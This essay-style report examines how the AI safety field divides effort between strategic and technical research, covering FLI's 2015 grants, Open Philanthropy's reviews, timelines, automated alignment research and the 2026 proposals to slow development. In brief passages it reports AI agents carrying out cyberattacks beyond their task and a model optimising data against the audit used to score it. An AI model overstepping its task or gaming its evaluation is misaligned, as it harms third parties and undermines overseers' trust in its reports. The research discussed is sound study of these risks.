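Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows that staying free to criticise an AI company after leaving it can put a lot of money at risk. He worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He then refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take shares from former staff over such promises. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, came out a year after he left, and it's hard to imagine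 OpenAI publishing it.

*Wired* reported in December 2025 that an economist, Tom Cunningham, had left OpenAI because he felt that its economic research was turning into advocacy. A senior executive responded in an internal message that the company should build solutions as well as publish findings about problems. That may be a reasonable policy for a company, but outsiders wouldn't know which unwelcome findings it had left unpublished.

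Departures also change the mix of views among the remaining staff. If the employees most worried about a company keep leaving, its strategists can all be honest and still reassure its leaders more than a representative sample of experts would.

Strategists outside AI companies aren't fully independent either. A university faculty closed FHI, just as OpenAI closed its teams. GovAI and Forethought rely on donations, and Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's philanthropic money, so most independent strategists can't safely ignore its opinion. Still, Coefficient Giving doesn't review its grantees' papers before publication, and it doesn't need its grantees to conclude that a product is safe to sell.

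The best place for a strategist therefore depends on the question they are studying. Someone forecasting next year's models, or deciding what tests a model must pass before release, needs inside information and can do much of the work within a company. Someone studying whether governments should limit AI companies should be independent of them, even if that means knowing less. Moving between companies and independent organisations can help, and so can temporary posts. Several of FHI's junior researchers worked in government for a time, where they saw the constraints officials face without becoming permanent employees.

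### How the Future of Life Institute divided its first grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit based in Boston, ran the first programme of open grants for AI safety in 2015, mainly with money from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million between them. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the 37 winners and puts the total at $7.1 million, though the individual awards add up to $6.7 million and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. Sorting the listed awards by title gives a rough division:

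| Kind of award | Number | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 25 | $4.03M | 60% |
| Strategic research centre | 1 | $1.50M | 22% |
| Other strategic research | 3 | $0.27M | 4% |
| Law, policy, economics and professional ethics | 4 | $0.46M | 7% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45M | 7% |

Strategic research got 26% of the money, far more than its share of people in any narrow count today. But most of that came from one award to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre. Without that award, the share would have been 5%.

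Even the 26% is probably too high, because the grant seems to have covered technical work as well as strategy. The application said that the centre would study the long-term effects of AI, the strategic implications of systems that surpass people, and possible policy responses. But the Cambridge partner, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, announced that the money was for "policy and technical research" (*£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, 2015). Oxford University likewise expected FHI to become the world's largest institute working on both technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

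The competition's rules did much to produce this division. FLI invited applications for research projects and, separately, for new centres concentrating on policy and forecasting, so it had made room for a large strategic award before its reviewers read any proposals. This followed from FLI's view of the field. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, an FLI document, has sections on forecasting and policy alongside the technical ones, and credits Luke Muehlhauser with a list of possible strategic projects.

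FLI also had to pay out Musk's donation evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, according to Open Philanthropy, which contributed to the programme. That made it almost impossible to spend the full amount if any winning project lasted only one or two years. FLI also told finalists that it was more likely to fund proposals under $100,000. Some applicants considered withdrawing, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure was one reason why deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, was under-represented.

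One of the smaller awards funded a study of how to make such decisions. Owen Cotton-Barratt received $119,670, or 1.8% of the total, to model the marginal cost-effectiveness of different kinds of AI safety work. The model would allow for uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive, for diminishing returns, and for people's tendency to answer near-term questions better than distant ones. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) couldn't use the results in its first round, but it still had $4 million to spend. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, it planned to concentrate that money on whichever areas proved most promising.

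Another small award went to AI Impacts, then a project at MIRI. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that the $49,310 award and $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. The group's surveys are widely quoted, so probably few technical projects on the list have reached as many people for as little money.

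### What Open Philanthropy thought of the results

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to FLI's programme. It explained that it was too early to be confident about which research would matter once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, and that it wanted experts with different backgrounds to try different approaches. It listed forecasting among the directions it found promising, though with low confidence. It set the size of its grant by working out what it would cost to fund every proposal that the reviewers had rated among the strongest. This was a comparison at the margin, but between individual proposals rather than between strategy and technical work.

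The choice of reviewers affected the outcome. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, joined the panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten reached the second round, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says those proposals probably wouldn't have advanced without him. An equally energetic adviser who specialised in strategy might have shifted the list towards strategy work.

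In the same review, Open Philanthropy named four projects as especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more that it might have been willing to fund itself. It thought it probably would not have funded the six policy and strategy projects, and that some of them might have gone ahead without FLI's money. It had not examined any project in depth and said it had little confidence in these judgements.

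Its main aim was to build an academic field, and the results it could count were 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Computer scientists already had journals and conferences in which to publish and meet, but strategists mostly did not, so a good strategy project could score badly on these counts.

Yet Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about proposals that claimed to address AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. A reviewer can usually tell whether a proposed experiment is competent, but judging whether it will reduce the danger from future AI requires strategic thinking, and applicants have an obvious reason to be optimistic about that.

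By 2021 Open Philanthropy said that a lack of strategic clarity was holding back its grants on AI governance. Its calls for proposals have still been more specific about technical work than about strategy. In February 2025 it invited technical proposals in 21 named research areas and expected to spend about $40 million. The governance call described earlier includes strategic analysis as one broad category among several. Unlike an interpretability researcher, who could find a suitable topic on the technical list, a strategist still had to persuade the funder that the question was worth asking.

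### Should donors expect most strategic projects to fail?

A reader of the paper by Rozendal and colleagues argued that donors will inevitably find abstract research hard to evaluate. Nobody can directly test a claim about the distant future, so confidence in it requires several very different methods to give the same answer, and few donors can judge them all. Donors then rely on arguments that are easy to follow. The reader thought that, as a result, people would prepare only for dangers that many of them could understand.

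The reader proposed that rich funders take more risks. A foundation with $10 billion has to spend $500 million to $1 billion a year to stop its fund from growing, so it can afford to occasionally put $1 million into ideas that most people think are crazy. Rozendal and colleagues recommended something similar called "hits-based giving", in which a few great successes make up for many failures.

If a funder makes 20 equal grants and 19 achieve nothing, the last one has to do as much good as 20 ordinary grants to make up for the rest. Investors in start-ups accept similar odds, but they have two advantages over funders of strategy. They eventually find out which companies made money, so they can learn to choose better, and they can't lose more than they invested. A strategic idea can do far more harm than the grant was worth, for example by leading a government to believe it must win a race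 to superintelligence. If one of the 20 grants does as much harm as the successful one does good, the portfolio does no good overall.

Given these differences, a donor can be generous with small grants for gathering facts, as FLI was with AI Impacts, because a wasted grant costs little and a mistaken one is fairly easy to correct. A donor should be more careful with projects meant to persuade governments of a bold new plan.

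Donors can also leave some of the judging to people better placed to do it. FHI hired researchers on two- or three-year contracts and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered an extension to only about 30% of them. It expected most hires not to work out, but the colleagues who decided whom to keep had argued with each researcher for years. Sandberg concluded that long-term money with few conditions is more useful than a large sum. The donor still has to pick the right institute, but that is one decision every few years instead of dozens.

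### Which choices compared the two kinds of work?

| Choice | Stated comparison of value | What else shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| FHI moves from human enhancement towards AI, around 2010 | Yes, between subjects | Its work on enhancement was coming to an end |
| FHI adds a governance programme, 2017 | Partly: a technical solution might not be enough | New money, and Dafoe's arrival |
| GovAI leaves Oxford, 2021 | No | The faculty's restrictions |
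| FLI funds a strategic research centre, 2015 | No | A separate category in the competition |
| Open Philanthropy adds to FLI's programme, 2015 | Yes, between proposals | The reviewers, and the rules on Musk's donation |
| OpenAI breaks up its mission alignment team, 2026 | No | A wider reorganisation |

FHI came closest to choosing by marginal value, but it was comparing subjects, and it could choose this way only after donors gave it unrestricted money. MIRI chose mathematics in 2013 mainly because of what its staff were good at and what other groups were already doing. None of these organisations published an estimate of what one more strategist would achieve compared with one more technical researcher.

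The small number of strategists in the field is therefore poor evidence that strategic research deserves only a small share of effort. That number depended a good deal on who was available, which results reviewers could recognise and which institutions allowed hiring. The closest thing to a direct comparison is Open Philanthropy's 2017 review, which favoured the technical projects, but it was brief and used a standard that suited them.

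## How does the balance change as advanced AI comes closer and does research itself?

A division of effort that was right in 2017 could be wrong by 2026. Research is useful only if people have time to act on the results, and AI systems now do some of the research.

### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that some work is worth much more when done early, and other work when done late. His reason for waiting was "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safe may later find that another risk was bigger, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. People who wait know more about the threat and can choose their work better.

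Ord gave four reasons for starting early. A change of course does more good the sooner it happens. New skills and better-run organisations are useful for longer if they come early. An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. And some research has to happen in stages, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least sure of the last reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

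He guessed that research on a specific risk in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended more work on direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and more research on specific risks after that.

Strategic research mostly sets direction, so Ord's argument favoured it in 2014. But the decade he wrote about ended in 2024, and the same argument could now favour technical work, depending on how much time is left. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Those dates were then 25 to 35 years away.

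The record since then is mixed. MIRI's leaders lost hope in its technical programme, as Ord's point about nearsightedness would suggest. But in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI from people's judgements, and five years later it was used to train ChatGPT. Ord did allow for some early technical research to find out whether a risk was credible, give the subject academic standing or attract supporters, but he still counted these as ways of improving direction or growth.

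### How many years are left?

Strategic research can also come too late. Rozendal and colleagues conceded in 2019 that it "needs enough time to pay off", but they were reluctant to assume that time was short. They thought raising the alarm without nuance, or building a research field in a hurry, could do serious or lasting harm. They also expected slower strategies to be very valuable, even after allowing for the chance that AI would arrive first.

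Forecasters disagree enough about when advanced AI will arrive to change the advice on how to divide effort. In April 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave median dates of 2028 and 2030 for an "automated coder", meaning an AI that could take over the programming at a leading AI company. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, reported a median expert date of 2050 for general AI.

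These are different milestones. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its date rests on the assumption that this happens before 2100. An automated coder could arrive in 2030 and general AI in 2050, but only if automated coding speeds up the rest of AI research much less than the AI Futures Project expects.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the dates matter. Suppose five people spend two years on a strategic study that then makes the 620 technical researchers in McAleese's count 1% more useful until the deadline. Alternatively, the five could spend three months on a narrower study that makes the researchers 0.1% more useful. The table shows how many years of technical work each study gains per year of work put into it.

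| Years left when the study starts | Two-year study | Three-month study |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

A result below 1 means the five would have done more good as ordinary technical researchers. With 24 years left, about what Ord expected in 2014, the slow study is better. With four years left, the quick one is better, and with two years left neither is worth doing. Rapid growth in the number of technical researchers would raise all the positive figures. The comparison also overstates the relative value of technical work, because a two-year experiment can finish too late just as a two-year study can.

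The deadline for strategic research depends on the question. A plan for governing automated AI research has to be ready by the time that research is automated, so the most relevant forecasts are those of when an automated coder will arrive. A study of who should own resources in space may have longer. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for slow, general studies more than the case for strategic research as a whole.

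### Buying time

In 2022 Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen argued that more people should work on delaying advanced AI instead of doing technical research. One advantage of a delay is that it gives everyone working on safety more time. If there were about 300 technical researchers that year, as McAleese estimated, a delay of a little over a day would have given them, between them, as much extra working time as one more researcher would add in a year. With 620 researchers, a delay of about 14 hours would be enough.

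This arithmetic makes buying time look easier than it is. Few people can delay the whole industry by even a day, and a clumsy attempt could speed up the race instead. The extra time also helps only if researchers use it well.

Buying time consists largely of persuasion and negotiation, so it competes for people with both strategic and technical research. But it also creates a need for strategy, because someone has to work out which actions would cause a delay and when a delay would do the most good. A later delay may be better, since researchers would have more advanced systems to study and more help from AI. One commenter on the 2026 proposals wrote that a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that six more months might now be decisive because AI agents had made the best alignment researchers much faster.

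### What automated researchers have done

The best recent evidence on AI doing safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers, which looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller models. The behaviours included deception, flattery of users, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

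Five automated researchers worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the score where the others could see it. The rules banned copying behaviour from a stronger model or using the test data. A separate program checked the code for violations.

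On each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of possible improvement achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of its results on three to five benchmarks, so a method that achieved 90% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third scored zero overall. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

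The automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in technical safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the automated researchers beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But Claude's best method outperformed the best human proposal by only 20%.

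The contest was also uneven, because people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the automated researchers' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. Still, they paid people $150 an hour, while an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run. Running five of them for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day.

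Another experiment was closer to the work of an AI company. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72% of it in the released version. But Sonnet 5 was searching for training data that would improve the model's score on the same automated audit that produced these figures, so the result may overstate how safe the model had become.

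The original title on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, didn't limit the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title is more accurate, because the automated researchers only worked on failures that people had already learned to measure. The results also depended on having a good set of benchmarks, since training against a single benchmark didn't produce improvements that carried over to other tests.

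### Does cheap technical work make strategy more valuable?

If AI can do measurable technical work for a few dollars an hour, people may do more good on questions nobody knows how to score. In the earlier formula, with 10 strategists and 200 technical researchers, strategy was under-supplied if it mattered more than 1/20 as much as technical work. If AI did the work of another 1,800 technical researchers, that threshold would fall to 1/200.

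The formula treats an automated researcher as a replacement for a human one, but automation could instead make human researchers more productive. Suppose a technical project takes 80 hours of experiments and 20 hours of deciding what to measure and interpreting the results. If AI takes over the experiments, one person can complete five projects in the time a single project used to take. Technical researchers with good judgement would then become more valuable. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, another Anthropic study, that they had far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. People in that position should welcome automation but may have no reason to become strategists.

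Human judgement may not remain necessary for choosing methods. Chen and colleagues gave the AI a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let it choose its own direction in another 30, and both groups of runs did about equally well. However, people had already chosen the problems, benchmarks and rules for both groups.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why much technical research may stay hard to automate: it includes tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. One is deciding how much a test on a safe model reveals about a more dangerous one. Another is combining evidence. Three tests that each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model will all pass it only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but could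 all pass it up to 10% of the time if they share the same flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make such errors harder to find. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. Copies of the same model may also share blind spots. In other sciences, later experiments often correct such mistakes, but with advanced AI the correction might come only after a company has released a dangerous system.

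They also count dividing resources between research directions as one of these difficult tasks. AI is therefore unlikely to give an answer soon, at least one that people could check, on how much effort strategic research deserves. But these tasks also include a lot of technical work, so a reason to move people to unscored questions isn't automatically a reason to move them to strategy.

AI is changing strategic research too, and it helped produce the counts of people and papers described earlier. AI companies can also train models to make forecasts that can be checked within months, because the results can be scored. The fact-gathering that Max Daniel recommended in 2019 took much more human time then than it does now. If AI makes fact-gathering easy, the scarce part of strategy will be deciding which facts matter and what to do about them.

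### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Wei Dai, who had urged MIRI in 2013 to do more strategy work, made a different case against working on measurable problems in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes that they probably won't release an AI while they know a legible problem is unsolved. Solving the problem would therefore bring the release forward and leave less time for problems they don't understand. On this view, work on highly legible problems may do little good or even cause harm, while explaining an illegible problem clearly is almost as useful as solving it.

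All ten problems that Chen and colleagues studied are legible in Dai's sense, since public tests exist for them. If Dai is right, automating work on these problems could speed up the release of AI systems that are still dangerous in ways nobody knows how to test for.

Several readers disagreed. One doubted that leaders would stop for a problem just because it was obvious, noting that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Dai's argument is much weaker if companies will release unsafe systems anyway. Another reader suggested that many hidden problems had been neglected for good reasons, or could wait until people had an advanced AI that accepted correction. Dai also discussed a counterargument he attributed to Christiano, that solving problems with current models may teach researchers what they need to solve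 harder ones.

In 2026, OpenAI slowed some of its work after its agents hacked another company, an extremely legible safety failure. This partly supports Dai's assumption, but a partial pause after a public incident doesn't show that a company would wait years to solve a problem that its leaders understood but that hadn't yet caused an incident.

Some of Dai's hidden problems are strategic. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously, and the possibility that AI will help attackers more than defenders. Dai found it hard to be hopeful that people could make all the problems on his list clear to those who needed to understand them. He thought future AI advisers might help, but they would have to be good at philosophy, and he thought making them so was also neglected. His argument supports explaining strategic problems to decision-makers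 at least as much as discovering new ones.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies began asking publicly for strategic answers. On 28 July, more than 1,200 of them published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but it didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

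*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the letter and statements from some signatories. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan how to do it. The signatories were unusually senior. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn figures, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

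On 4 September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws asked AI companies to coordinate their pace of development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The letter describes a public-good problem like the one that holds back shared research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company thought it could risk slowing down alone.

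Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the employees' letter and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to the summary in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI had started helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their task. Both were recent developments in AI, so his case did not obviously depend on strategic research. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work permanently inside it, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

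Researchers had already worked on when companies should pause development. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper, proposes a scheme in which developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites the survey of 51 experts described earlier, in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But there was little research on the tests themselves, and *Coordinated Pausing* found only one introductory paper on them. The 2026 letter also raises a different problem, which is that a series of individually acceptable models could still improve too quickly for society to prepare. Testing one model's abilities doesn't show what pace of improvement would be too fast.

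Verification was more developed in theory than in practice. The research on computing power had shown why chips are easier to monitor than algorithms. On 9 July, 19 days before the letter, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, whose six writers include Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Plan A* proposed that each country regulate its own companies while other countries checked compliance. The checks would rely on the fact that nearly all the relevant chips are in large data centres. But governments would still have to build and test the verification equipment, so much of the remaining work is technical, even though its purpose is strategic.

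Amodei's evaluators could check whether staff inside a company followed the safety practices it claimed to follow, but they couldn't detect a secret project in another country. Amodei also said any slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, and he supported tighter controls on chips. China would have less reason to join an agreement designed to keep it behind. Some coordination between American companies would also face legal obstacles and need government support. Even a good general plan could fail because of these problems, which are mostly questions for tactics research.

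People agreed least about how to use the extra time. Amodei thought that even one or two more years before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used them to improve alignment, interpretability, testing and day-to-day safety practices. MIRI's leaders want a much longer halt, to allow time to enhance human intelligence. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. These proposals differ partly because it is still unclear how hard alignment is. None of them establishes which research should get the extra time, though the results from Chen and colleagues suggest that it shouldn't all go to problems AI can already work on cheaply.

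By November the discussion had moved to laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing to follow them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected to the assumption that competent management and moderate caution could make the risks acceptable. If Mowshowitz is right, a short slowdown spent on better procedures would leave the main problem unsolved.

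These proposals are good evidence that influential people wanted strategic answers, especially about coordination and verification. They are weaker evidence that anyone would act on those answers, since the letter's signatories were asking a government to do something they couldn't do alone. The proposals also show that such work has to start early. The AI Futures Project had spent most of the previous year on its plan. A team that began a similar plan when the letter appeared would finish in mid-2027, only months before the earlier of the AI Futures Project's two median dates for an automated coder.
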